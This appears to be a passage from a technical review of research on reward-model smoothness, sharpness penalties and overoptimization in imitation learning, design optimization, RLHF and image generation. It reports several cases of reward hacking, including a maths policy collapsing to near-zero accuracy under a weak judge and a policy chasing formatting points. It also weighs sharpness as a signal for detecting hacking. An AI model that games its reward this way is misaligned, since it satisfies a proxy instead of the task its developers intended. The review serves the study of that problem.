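Blondé and colleagues trained off-policy agents with and without a gradient penalty on the discriminator. Without it, the agents earned almost no return except in the easiest environment. Spectral normalization alone helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped much more, but the agents' return was still far below the expert's. With the gradient penalty, the agents came close to the expert's return, and label smoothing then made little difference. Penalizing only slopes above the penalty's target slope worked about as well as pushing every slope towards it, so the benefit seems to come from avoiding steepness.

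On-policy agents, which learn only from fresh experience, reached peak performance even without the penalty. The penalty slowed learning for two of the five robots and sped it up for the other three, most clearly for a humanoid, the hardest to control. Without the penalty, the same kind of learned reward thus failed with one training algorithm and worked with another, so at least part of the need for smoothness comes from the algorithm rather than from errors in the reward. PPO and GRPO, which are common in RLHF, are on-policy or nearly so.

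In every environment but the easiest, the penalty gave higher and steadier returns when applied along the lines between the agent's examples and the expert's than when applied around either set. These lines shorten as the agent approaches the expert, so the penalty stays on the region the agent still has to cross. The two alternatives added noise of a fixed size to each example, so late in training they mostly penalized slopes in places the agent would never visit again.

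### How slopes add up over time

An agent cares about its total future reward, which can be much steeper than the reward for one step. Suppose the environment and the policy are both deterministic. A small change in the current state and action changes the next state by at most a factor A, and the policy responds to a change in state with a change in action at most B times as large. The combined change in state and action can then grow by a factor of g = A√(1 + B²) per step. If the reward has Lipschitz constant δ and a reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ, the slope of the total is at most

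δ · (1 + γg + (γg)² + …) = δ / (1 − γg), when γg is below 1.

With δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is about 9 for g = 0.9 and 100 for g = 1. For g = 1.1 the infinite sum diverges, and the first 50 steps alone allow a slope of about 790. Blondé and colleagues call this growth "compounding variations". A smooth reward limits this growth only if the environment and the policy don't amplify small changes too much, and a robot balancing on one leg probably amplifies them.

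The formula in their paper is different, and it is wrong. It gives a limit of δ/√(1 − γ²C), where C is A² times the larger of 1 and B². If the state never changes, the reward equals the state, and γ = 0.9, then raising the state by 1 raises the total reward by 10, but the formula allows only 2.29. The proof assumes that the squared length of a sum of gradients is at most the sum of their squared lengths, which is false when the gradients point the same way. The bound above doesn't rely on this assumption and gives exactly 10 in the example, so the point about compounding still holds.

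The training of these agents already smoothed the critic somewhat, by adding noise to the actions at which the critic made its predictions. Blondé and colleagues show that this is roughly equivalent to a gradient penalty on the critic. The agents still failed without a penalty on the reward, which suggests that a smooth critic isn't enough, although the noise smoothed the critic only with respect to actions, not states.

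### Does satisfying the constraint predict success?

The next experiment comes closest to treating smoothness as a measurement. At the states and actions each agent visited during evaluation, Blondé and colleagues computed

exp(−max(0, ‖∇D‖ − 1)²).

The score is 1 wherever the discriminator's slope is at most 1, and falls to 0.78 for a slope of 1.5 and 0.02 for a slope of 3. It stayed near 0 without a penalty, was between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the robot, when the penalty applied around single examples, and was close to 1 when the penalty applied along the lines. Strengthening the penalty in steps from 0.001 to 10 also raised the score steadily. Settings with higher scores tended to have higher returns, and the paper concludes that each is a good predictor of the other.

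This is limited evidence that smoothness helps, because it rests on comparing two sets of plots, with no correlation coefficient. All the variation came from changing the penalty, so the same pattern would appear if the penalty helped for some other reason. Success may also cause smoothness. When an agent behaves like the expert, the discriminator's best output is flat, at about 0.5 everywhere. When an agent fails, the discriminator can easily tell the two apart, and its output has to rise from near 0 to near 1 somewhere between them. The evidence would be stronger if slopes measured early in training predicted returns much later.

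### Half a million agents

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* and reached a more moderate conclusion. Their ten tasks used five walking or running robots and a robot hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Demonstrations came from trained agents in eight tasks and from people in the other two, which were second versions of the door and hammer tasks. In the main experiment, they varied 43 settings at random. For each regularizer, they reported the 95th percentile of performance, roughly what a developer could expect from the best of 13 random configurations.

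Spectral normalization did best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout (which switches off random parts of a network during training) and weight decay were about equal and only slightly worse. On the four easiest tasks, well-tuned agents performed excellently with no explicit regularizer. Those tasks used four of the robots for which Blondé and colleagues had found the gradient penalty necessary.

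The discriminator's learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement. Blondé and colleagues used a single configuration. Orsini and colleagues found that unregularized discriminators did much better at learning rates 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the agent. They suspect that learning this slowly is itself a form of regularization. The gradient penalty was therefore necessary in the configuration Blondé and colleagues used, but not in some others.

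The ranking of methods changed again with human demonstrations. Regularization helped more with these than with demonstrations by trained agents, but a method called PUGAIL did better than spectral normalization on both tasks. PUGAIL treats the agent's examples as unlabelled instead of assuming they are all non-expert, and it changes only the discriminator's loss, without constraining its weights or slopes. Two tasks are a small sample, but the result may be relevant to reward models for language because they also learn from human data.

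In some tasks, the best regularizer also depended on how Orsini and colleagues rescaled the robot's measurements. Rescaling should affect a smoothness constraint, because the constraint's meaning depends on the units of distance. For example, measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians makes the slope with respect to that angle 57 times smaller.

### Is everything that works a form of smoothing?

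In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also encourage smoothness, though less directly. They cite results that dropout at rate p multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 − p, and that weight decay on the last layer controls the whole network's Lipschitz constant. This is plausible given the best settings in the large study, which switched off 75% of the hidden units and used far stronger weight decay than is usual in supervised learning.

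But almost anything that restrains a network can be described as smoothing it, so the reply has to be tested with measurements. Orsini and colleagues ranked the regularizers by return, while Blondé and colleagues measured slopes only for versions of the gradient penalty. Someone could measure the discriminator's slope along the agent's path for every regularizer, including PUGAIL and a very low learning rate. If smoothness matters most, methods that produce similar slopes should produce similar returns, and a method that leaves the discriminator steep should fail.

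A second experiment could reduce memorization without limiting slopes, for instance by giving the discriminator thousands of recordings instead of ten. If unconstrained discriminators then worked, memorization would be the underlying problem and steep slopes would be a symptom.

### Smaller steps instead of smaller slopes

Spectral normalization may also help by changing how fast a network learns. Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2022), in *Effects of Spectral Normalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show this for ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added at each layer). Dividing each layer's weights by its spectral norm divides the output by the product of the norms. If training treats the norms as constants when computing gradients, every weight's gradient is divided by the same product, apart from any change in the loss. For three layers with norms of 2, 2 and 3, the gradients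 are 12 times smaller. As the weights grow during training, the steps shrink, much as they would if the learning rate were being lowered.

The simple relation in the derivation no longer holds when the network has bias terms, because normalization can then change which units are active. Mehta and colleagues also trained with Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. This cancels most of any constant scaling of the gradients, so smaller gradients alone may not explain their results. Gogianu and colleagues provide more direct evidence with their Atari agent, which got most of the benefit of spectral normalization from a change to the weight updates alone.

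Mehta and colleagues normalized the critic of a team of agents in StarCraft battles, where the agents got rewards only for deaths, victories and defeats. This clearly improved performance in two of three very hard battles. In a simpler warehouse game, normalization made learning slightly faster but didn't change the final result. Both games supplied the rewards themselves, so the benefit can't have come from correcting a learned reward.

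A similar effect may occur in imitation learning. If spectral normalization slows the discriminator, that would fit the finding that a very low learning rate can replace a regularizer. It would also fit the smoothness explanation, because a network that learns slowly has less time to become steep.

Blondé and colleagues blur the distinction themselves with an extension that multiplies the reward by a factor of at most 1. This lowers the Lipschitz constant, and since they define robustness by that constant, they call the method provably more robust. But a constant factor only changes the reward's units. They note that the equivalent change in a GAN would amount to lowering the generator's learning rate.

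### Climbing a fixed surrogate

In offline design optimization, the learned score stays fixed while the search runs. An engineer has measured results for a set of past designs and tests new ones only after the search ends. A network called a surrogate learns to predict the result from the design. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, a program changes a design step by step to raise the prediction. The surrogate serves as the reward model, and the search can overoptimize it by moving to designs unlike the measured ones, where its predictions are too high.

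*Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty called BOSS to the surrogate's training. The penalty estimates the chance that small random changes to the surrogate's weights will shift its average prediction over the dataset by more than 0.1. The algorithm also adjusts the distribution of these changes, within narrow limits, to maximize that chance, while the surrogate is trained to reduce it.

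*Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler constraint called IGNITE. When the surrogate's weights change by a small length ρ, its average prediction can shift by at most about ρ times the length of that average's gradient with respect to the weights. IGNITE keeps this product below a threshold by strengthening the penalty whenever the product exceeds it.

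Both methods limit the surrogate's weight sharpness, not how fast its prediction changes with the design. They also measure sharpness only for the average prediction. If a weight change raises the predictions for half of the designs by 1 and lowers the rest by 1, the average stays the same and neither method penalizes the change, although it could reverse the ranking. A weight change that adds 1 to every prediction is penalized in full, although it leaves the ranking unchanged. Shifting scale between the layers' weights can also change both methods' sharpness values.

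The two papers tested the methods on Design-Bench, a set of tasks that includes designing DNA sequences, robot bodies and superconductors. They added each penalty to 11 existing optimizers, and each optimizer proposed 128 designs. The table shows the gain in the best design's normalized score, in hundredths. In the six tasks used for BOSS, the best designs in the training data have normalized scores between 0.40 and 0.88.

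| Method | Combinations of optimizer and task | Better | Worse | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSS | 66 | 56 | 3 | 0.8 |
| IGNITE | 44 | 35 | 4 | 0.5 |

The gains are frequent but small. The papers report average gains of 2.1 and 1.9, but these include only the cases that improved. Over all cases, the averages are 1.8 and 1.5. Each method's largest gain came with the same optimizer, REINFORCE. With BOSS, that gain was from 0.66 to 0.96 on a DNA task. Many other gains are smaller than the variation between runs. On one robot task, for example, BOSS raised the average from 1.92 to 2.01, but the standard deviations were 0.91 and 1.54. Also, only the best of 128 designs is scored, so a surrogate could score well while being wrong about most of the others.

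IGNITE's failures resemble those of smoothness constraints elsewhere. It made results worse when its threshold was too loose or so tight that the surrogate no longer fit its data. It also slightly worsened the results of an optimizer called COMs on both DNA tasks. COMs already lowers the surrogate's predictions for designs that a short search finds, so it may have had less to gain.

Simpler regularizers provided part of the benefit, as they had in imitation learning. On the task of designing a four-legged robot's body with REINFORCE, IGNITE raised the score by 0.096, SAM by 0.079, and two standard penalties on the size of the weights by 0.052 and 0.042. With gradient ascent on the same task, SAM lowered the score by 0.013.

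Dao and colleagues support IGNITE with a theorem that low sharpness on the training data implies low sharpness on new designs. The theorem assumes that the average prediction is strictly convex in the weights, which isn't true of ordinary neural networks. They do show that the effect carried over in practice. In one DNA task, IGNITE cut the surrogate's sharpness from 1.07 to 0.63 on designs found by gradient ascent, though stable predictions can still be wrong.

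The result most relevant to overoptimization comes from Dao and colleagues, who ran COMs and gradient ascent for different numbers of steps, with and without BOSS. The versions without BOSS's penalty did better at first but fell behind as the search continued. If this pattern held for reward models, a developer using the penalty would see slower early progress but a true reward that holds up under stronger optimization.

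### From a moving reward to a frozen one

If an imitation learning agent finds behaviour that scores well but looks nothing like the expert's, the discriminator soon trains on it as an example of the agent's behaviour and learns to score it lower. Errors in the reward can therefore be temporary, and smoothness may help simply by giving the agent and its critic a signal they can learn from in the meantime. In RLHF with a frozen reward model, such errors last throughout training.

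Policies trained on a fixed reward from adversarial imitation can perform badly. In a maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, new policies trained on two such rewards did far worse than policies trained on the true reward. The experiment didn't compare smooth and steep versions of these rewards, so it doesn't show whether a smoothness constraint would have helped.

Blondé and colleagues also tested a reward fixed from the start. It came from a network trained only on the expert's data, and it was high for behaviour similar to that data. In every environment, the agents learned to keep going until time ran out but then stopped improving. Their explanation is that once an agent was roughly similar to the expert, almost everything it did earned the same reward. A penalty on steep slopes would not have fixed this, because the reward was already too flat to distinguish adequate from expert behaviour.

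Design surrogates resemble frozen reward models more closely, and evidence from them supports penalizing sharpness during training. There is much less evidence on using sharpness to choose between surrogates. On the DNA task above, without a penalty, gradient ascent's surrogate was more than four times as sharp as REINFORCE's (1.07 against 0.24). Yet in the BOSS experiments, the two optimizers' best designs without a penalty scored almost the same on that task, 0.65 and 0.66. The comparison is rough because the optimizers search differently and the figures come from separate experiments.

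## Does sharpness track reward hacking in language and image models?

Two papers from 2026 link reward hacking to sharpness, one in language models and the other in image generators. If the link is reliable, developers could monitor sharpness without human judgment and stop training when it rises. Both papers also report that penalizing sharpness improves the trained model, which supports using sharpness as a training aid but not necessarily as a measurement.

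### Three curves in one training run

Ackermann and colleagues trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. A gold model with 8 billion parameters supplied the true reward, and the proxy learned from 278,496 pairs of summaries that the gold model had labelled. In one run, with a 1-billion-parameter policy from the Pythia family, they recorded three quantities alongside the proxy reward:

- the gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient of the average proxy reward with respect to the policy's weights
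- the policy's weight sharpness, estimated from 32 random shifts of those weights
- the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of summaries that the current policy writes and the gold model labels

The loss indicates how well the proxy judges the policy's current behaviour, which developers normally can't see.

A KL penalty normally pulls the policy towards its starting point, but this run used reference resets, which made the current policy the new reference every 200 steps. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the proxy reward climbed quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the Bradley–Terry loss fell together.

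The pattern repeated after each reset, which makes it better evidence than a single shared rise. But the resets may explain it. Each one lets the policy change quickly before it settles again, and any quantity that depends on how fast the policy is changing would follow the same cycle. The evidence is also limited to a plot of one run, with no correlation coefficient.

The Bradley–Terry loss is an imperfect measure of accuracy too, because it depends on which pairs the policy produces. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a reward model identical to the true reward has an average loss of 0.69 on two equally good summaries and 0.37 on two whose true rewards differ by 2 points. If the policy starts writing summaries that differ more in quality, the loss falls even if the reward model is no more accurate. Ackermann and colleagues' theory concerns only the excess above this unavoidable loss, but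 their plots show the total loss.

Resets did produce better policies in most cases. The policies' win rate against reference summaries, as judged by the gold model, rose from 62.2% to 78.1% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 68.5% to 76.4% for a larger one. It also rose from 54.1% to 70.2% for the smaller of two Qwen models, but fell slightly for the larger, from 82.5% to 82.0%.

A looser KL penalty doesn't fully explain these gains. Each round with a KL weight of λ ideally contributes a factor of e^(r/λ) to a response's probability, so five rounds would have the same effect as one round with a weight of λ/5. Yet in the Pythia experiments, resets gave a higher gold reward than any fixed weight tried, even at a similar proxy reward. Lowering the weight gradually closed only part of the gap. So the path training takes affects the gold reward, and a preference for flat regions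 is one possible reason.

### Penalizing the gradient norm

Resets need many extra training steps, so Ackermann and colleagues also penalize the gradient norm directly, which they call gradient regularization. An exact penalty would require the gradient of a gradient, which is expensive. They approximate it with a small shift of the policy's weights:

1. Generate eight responses to each prompt and score them with the proxy.
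2. Compute the gradient g₁ of the training loss, which is low when the proxy reward is high.
3. Shift the weights by ε · g₁, with ε = 0.001. Leave the embeddings and the output layer alone.
4. Compute the gradient g₂ at the shifted weights, using the same responses.
5. Return to the original weights and update them with g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁)/ε, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

They also cap the lengths of g₁, g₂ and the combined gradient so that a sudden spike can't destabilize training.

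Suppose the loss depends on one weight and equals ½kw², where k is the curvature. Then g₁ = kw, and the combined gradient is kw · (1 + γk). With γ = 0.03, the penalty enlarges the gradient by 3% where k = 1 and quadruples it where k = 100. The penalty therefore mainly affects sharply curved directions.

In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so they cancel and the update uses only g₂. This is the same as SAM, except that the length of the shift varies with the gradient. The penalty added little time. In one of these experiments, it lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

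Reusing the old responses in step 4 is a shortcut, because the shifted policy would write slightly different ones. Ackermann and colleagues compared reused and fresh responses on the summarization task with the small Pythia model, using one run per setting. The best win rate was 58.4% with reused responses and 53.0% with fresh ones, although fresh sampling is closer to the theory. They attribute the difference to the extra noise from fresh sampling. Both figures are below the 62.2% that the same model reached on this task with an ordinary KL penalty. The setups may differ, but these runs provide no evidence that the explicit penalty beats a KL penalty on this task.

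The strongest evidence for a connection with accuracy comes from an experiment in which they varied the penalty's strength. They trained a half-billion-parameter policy on the summarization task and measured the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss on 4,096 pairs from the policy. Stronger penalties led to lower losses, and a strong enough penalty pushed the loss below its value at the start of training. Neither resets nor a KL penalty did this. The caveat about the total loss applies here too, but drift over time can't explain a difference between penalty strengths.

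### Results against a KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues then trained Qwen models to follow general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial language model, chose the better response in each training pair and later judged the finished policies against reference answers. These are the win rates:

| Regularization | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
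| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did best at every size, but its margin over the KL penalty was under 2 points for the two smaller models. For the middle size, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the procedure three times, with a new starting policy and reward model each time. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points, but resets did best in the third repetition, with 42.4% against 40.2%. That repetition had the most accurate reward model, which fits the idea that gradient regularization helps most when the reward model is weak. Three repetitions are too few to establish this.

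Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early based on its win rate on training prompts, so the table compares policies near their best. It doesn't show how far overoptimization would have lowered quality if training had continued, and the definition of trustworthiness used here depends on that drop.

The methods also used different learning rates, since 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best for gradient regularization and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the others. Tuning each method separately is fair for finding the best method. But if gradient regularization helps partly by making faster training stable, its advantage is weaker evidence about the reward model's errors. For the largest model, the search covered only two strengths for the KL penalty and one for gradient regularization.

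The largest differences came from school mathematics problems, where a language model with 1.5 billion parameters judged the answers and could see the correct one. For comparison, other policies trained with a program that checks answers exactly. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

| Regularization | Exact checker, 0.5 billion | Exact checker, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
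|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the larger policy went from solving over a third of the problems to solving almost none, a clear case of reward hacking. Gradient regularization prevented this collapse. In a run with the smaller policy, the gradient norm rose as reward hacking began.

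The advantage over the KL penalty is less certain, because Ackermann and colleagues reused penalty strengths from earlier experiments without tuning them for mathematics. A different KL weight might have done better than 55.5%. The figures for the larger policy also come from single runs. Gradient regularization did not remove all the harm from using a weak judge, since the smaller policy still finished 15 points below its counterpart trained with the exact checker.

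### A sharpness indicator for images

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* studies image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step. Its training methods send the gradient of the reward model's score back through the image to the generator, showing how each pixel should change to raise the score. An attacker constructing an adversarial example uses the same information. Sharp slopes in the reward model are therefore a more direct danger here than in ordinary RLHF, where the policy is trained using only the scores.

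The paper defines a sharpness indicator as

S₁ = average over images x of [r(x) − lowest r(x + ε) for shifts ε shorter than ρ].

S₁ measures how far a small change to the image can lower the score. Finding the worst change exactly is hard, so the paper approximates it with a single step of length ρ against the gradient of the score with respect to the image. For small ρ, S₁ is then about ρ times the length of that gradient.

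The paper tested the indicator by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, to raise its score from HPSv2, a network that predicts which images people prefer. During training, it tracked S₁ and the scores from two other preference networks, PickScore and ImageReward, which stood in for human judgment. S₁ correlated with PickScore at −0.80 and with ImageReward at −0.67, so images with sharper HPSv2 scores tended to score worse on the other two networks.

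The points behind these strong correlations all come from the same training run. Many things change steadily during training, and two quantities that drift in opposite directions will have a strong negative correlation even if neither affects the other. Suppose sharpness at five successive checkpoints is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and quality is 10, 9, 9, 7 and 6. The correlation is −0.96, but sharpness rose by 1 every time, whether quality fell by 2 or didn't fall at all, so a developer couldn't use the rises to tell when the damage occurred. Correlating the changes between neighbouring checkpoints would be a harder test. Comparing many runs stopped at the same step, or many reward models, would be better still.

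According to a footnote in the paper, searches with several steps are possible, but the single-step version correlates best with quality. A search with more steps should come closer to the true worst case. If it predicts quality less well, the single-step correlation may partly reflect something other than sharpness. Choosing the version with the highest correlation also tends to exaggerate the correlation, unless the researchers check it on fresh data.

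S₁ is also in reward units, so it depends on the scale of the scores, as a Lipschitz constant does. This can't have affected the reported correlations, because HPSv2 stayed frozen throughout the run. But a developer would need to standardize the scores before comparing S₁ between two reward models, or before applying a "dangerous" value of S₁ from one model to the other.

The stand-ins for human judgment also have weaknesses. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected 202 pairs of images in which one had visible defects, such as duplicated limbs, and the other didn't. HPS scored the better image higher in 53% of pairs, barely above chance. ImageReward did so in 68%, counting a tie as half. Hong and colleagues also trained generators against several kinds of reward, and these defects appeared under all of them. If a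 generator exploits a weakness that preference networks share, a second network's scores may not reflect the decline in quality. PickScore and HPSv2 are especially likely to share weaknesses because both began as CLIP models and were trained on human preferences.

### Flattening the image reward

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* proposes a remedy, RSA-FT, that changes what the generator learns from the reward model without changing the reward model itself. At each training step, RSA-FT shifts both the image and the generator's weights slightly in the directions that lower the reward fastest. It then computes the training gradient at the shifted image and weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The generator therefore learns to make images whose rewards stay high even after a small, unfavorable shift.

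This should remove narrow peaks. If an image scores well only because of a precise pattern of pixels, the shift breaks the pattern and the score drops. But the shift doesn't correct broad errors. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for every unit of colour saturation, with no limit. Within a distance ρ of any image, the lowest score is the image's own score minus 2ρ. Every image loses the same amount, so the generator has the same incentive to increase saturation as before. Hong and colleagues found that generators trained on HPS produced oversaturated colours. If HPS rewards saturation at a constant rate, flattening the score will not correct that bias.

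The paper added RSA-FT to four existing training methods, which differ mainly in which denoising steps they send the gradient through. The table shows scores on a standard set of prompts, without and with RSA-FT. It leaves out the paper's ImageReward figures for DRTune because they contradict each other.

| Training method | HPSv2 (optimized) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
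| DRaFT | 25.59 → 26.67 | 20.96 → 21.12 | −0.062 → 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 → 29.59 | 20.98 → 21.51 | −0.033 → 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 → 31.67 | 21.57 → 21.70 | 0.536 → 0.671 |
| DRTune | 30.63 → 31.16 | 21.34 → 21.52 | – |

Fine-tuning with DRaFT or AlignProp raised the optimized score but slightly lowered PickScore, which is mild overoptimization by that measure. With RSA-FT added, PickScore rose instead of falling.

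However, RSA-FT also raised the *optimized* score in every row, by as much as 4.5 points. If it worked by preventing the generator from earning undeserved points, it should, if anything, lower that score. The gains suggest that RSA-FT made training more effective overall, at least for AlignProp, which without it had barely improved on the original generator. ReFL without RSA-FT beat AlignProp with it on all three scores, so the choice of training method mattered more than flattening. Comparing generators with equal HPSv2 scores would separate resistance to hacking from better optimization.

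The paper states that shifting either the image or the weights alone helps, but its results for DRTune are mixed. On a second set of prompts, either shift alone lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83, and using both left it almost unchanged at 21.92. On a larger generator, Stable Diffusion 3, RSA-FT raised PickScore by 0.04 to 0.20.

RSA-FT might also work by keeping the generator close to its original version, as a KL penalty does. The paper compared images from the original and fine-tuned generators using FID, a standard distance between two sets of images. RSA-FT cut the distance from 76 to 49 with ReFL but raised it from 89 to 93 with DRTune. Staying close may therefore explain some of the benefit for ReFL, but not for DRTune.

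The only direct check on human preference is a study with 17 people. The paper presents it as support for RSA-FT but says it is too small for firm conclusions.

### Gains without a faulty reward model

In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, gradient regularization raised accuracy even when the exact checker supplied the reward, from 52.1% to 56.2% for the smaller policy and from 72.9% to 75.7% for the larger one. It should have had little effect there if it works by steering policies away from a reward model's errors.

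The total reward included up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for correct formatting, and without regularization the policy concentrated on the formatting. They regard this as reward hacking too, which is reasonable, but the fault lies in how the programmer weighted the two parts, not in an inaccurate reward model.

Their explanation is less convincing for a harder set of mathematics problems, where gradient regularization raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. Without regularization, accuracy on the hardest questions peaked early at 15.2% and then fell to 14.3%, while accuracy on easier questions held up better. Ackermann and colleagues call this a form of hacking in which the policy focuses on easy questions. But the program checks answers to hard questions as reliably as answers to easy ones, so the policy was learning unevenly rather than exploiting mistakes in the marking.

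Other researchers using exact checkers found benefits from similar methods but explained them differently. In *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025) gave less weight to tokens likely to cause large gradients. A model with 3 billion parameters went from solving 42% of a set of logic puzzles to 63%. They attribute the improvement to better generalization from the training questions to new ones. They also report a steadier gradient norm, but this follows partly from the design, because their weights multiply the gradient.

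*Flat-RLVR* (October 2026) is the most informative comparison because it measured flatness as well as performance. It added SAM to GRPO, again with a program checking the answers, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. To measure flatness, it added random noise to each policy's weights and recorded how much the training loss rose. It scaled the noise to the size of the weights, so rewriting the weights in an equivalent form has less effect on the measurement.

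| Training | Rise in loss under noise | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.443 | 15.6% | 64.8% |
| GRPO with SAM | 0.060 | 15.2% | 67.3% |

The second policy was about seven times flatter but no better on a single attempt, which is what the reward measures. Both policies trained on the same checker, so the difference in flatness can't come from the reward's accuracy. This shows that the training algorithm alone can greatly change sharpness.

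SAM did seem to preserve variety. After ordinary GRPO training, the model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems, all of which the original model could solve within 256 attempts. SAM reduced this to 2.8%. *Flat-RLVR* argues that GRPO makes common correct solutions ever more likely at the expense of rare ones, and that SAM slows this down. The uncertainty ranges for the last column of the table overlap, but the average also rose with two other training algorithms and with a second model. On programming tasks, variety increased but success on a single attempt fell from 56.7% to 54.5%.

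Sharpness-aware training can also help without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on human choices by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Lowering the probability of the rejected response can shift probability to whatever the model already favoured, making the preferred response less likely too. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* that SAM counteracts this, and they apply it only to the output layer to save computation.

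On the Reddit summarization task, Luo and colleagues' method raised the win rate from 84.2% to 89.6% against the starting model and from 34.8% to 36.6% against summaries that people had preferred. When the shift was 100 times the best size, the win rates fell to 81.6% and 29.3%, below those of ordinary DPO. The researchers measured flatness on a different, larger model, where the trace of the Hessian fell by 11%.

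Ackermann and colleagues found that reference resets helped GRPO much more than DPO, and suggested that this is because DPO has no reward model and therefore no sharp peaks for resets to avoid. The improvement that Luo and colleagues found suggests that flatness can help DPO anyway. If so, some of the benefit of flatness in RLHF may also come from better training of the policy rather than from avoiding errors in the reward.

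### Sharpness depends on where the policy is

A small example shows how much the policy's weight sharpness can change while the reward model stays the same. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with proxy scores of 2 and 0. It has one weight, w, and picks the higher-scoring response with probability p = σ(w). Its average reward is 2p, and the gradient with respect to w is 2p(1 − p).

| Probability of first response | Average proxy reward | Gradient | Largest drop when w shifts by up to 0.5 |
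|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The policy looks flatter in the second row because it nearly always gives the same response, so small changes to its weight hardly matter. The figures would be the same if the first response were really the worse one.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that watching the gradient norm could mislead developers if a proxy has flat but incorrect maxima. They didn't see this in their experiments and knew of no proxy with such maxima. But the mathematics policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained seems to have reached one, because it wrote one empty opening sentence and received the top score of 1.0. When every response in a group gets the same score, subtracting the group average leaves zero for each response, so the policy gradient is zero. The gradient norm would then be lowest when accuracy had reached zero.

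A rising gradient norm is also ambiguous. It accompanied hacking in the run with the language-model judge. In the summarization run, it jumped after every reset, and resets gave that model a much better final policy than a fixed KL penalty did. A developer who stopped training at the first jump would have lost most of that improvement. To use the gradient norm to detect reward hacking, developers would need to know how often it rises during training without hacking, and neither paper on reward hacking reports this.

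S₁ comes closer to describing the reward model itself, because it measures how the score responds to changes in an image. But the experiment computed it on images from a changing generator, so S₁ could rise because the generator had moved into a steeper region of the same reward function. Computing S₁ on a fixed set of images would give each reward model one value for that set.

Researchers could train many reward models, standardize their scores and measure their sharpness on the same responses. They could then test whether sharpness predicts how far optimization against each model can move a policy from its starting point, measured in KL divergence, before the gold reward falls.

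Ackermann and colleagues made a start on such a test when they ran their experiment with 1.5-billion-parameter models three times, using a different reward model each time. They compared the final win rates with the reward models' accuracy, but not with their sharpness. Under all three kinds of regularization, the most accurate reward model gave the highest win rate, although the starting policies also differed between runs.

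## Do other measures predict overoptimization better?

Accuracy is easy to compute once someone has labelled the comparisons, and it picked out the best of the three reward models that Ackermann and colleagues compared. Smoothness is therefore worth measuring only if it adds information beyond accuracy and a few other easily computed measures. All of these measures have flaws, but some have been tested on far more reward models than smoothness has.

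### Accuracy on the right comparisons

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons but reversed a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they took the gold reward gained by optimizing the proxy and divided it by the gain from optimizing the gold model directly. The rank correlation between this fraction and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty.

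The researchers call the link between a proxy's accuracy and the resulting policy weak because proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. If anything, the experiment makes accuracy look more predictive than it is, since reversing labels changes accuracy directly. The link could be weaker among reward models that differ in subtler ways, such as how they treat long answers.

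Accuracy would be all a developer needed if the proxy's only fault were independent, normally distributed noise. Let d be the amount of true reward that each extra point of proxy reward brings on average. Wen and colleagues write the accuracy under this assumption as an integral and solve it numerically, but it simplifies to

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π.

At 75% accuracy, then, half of the proxy gain is real, and at 90% accuracy, about 90% of it is. The experimental results didn't follow this curve. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell as best-of-n optimization increased, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including some that were about as accurate as proxies in the first case. The noise model can't explain any fall in gold reward, as Gao and colleagues had already pointed out.

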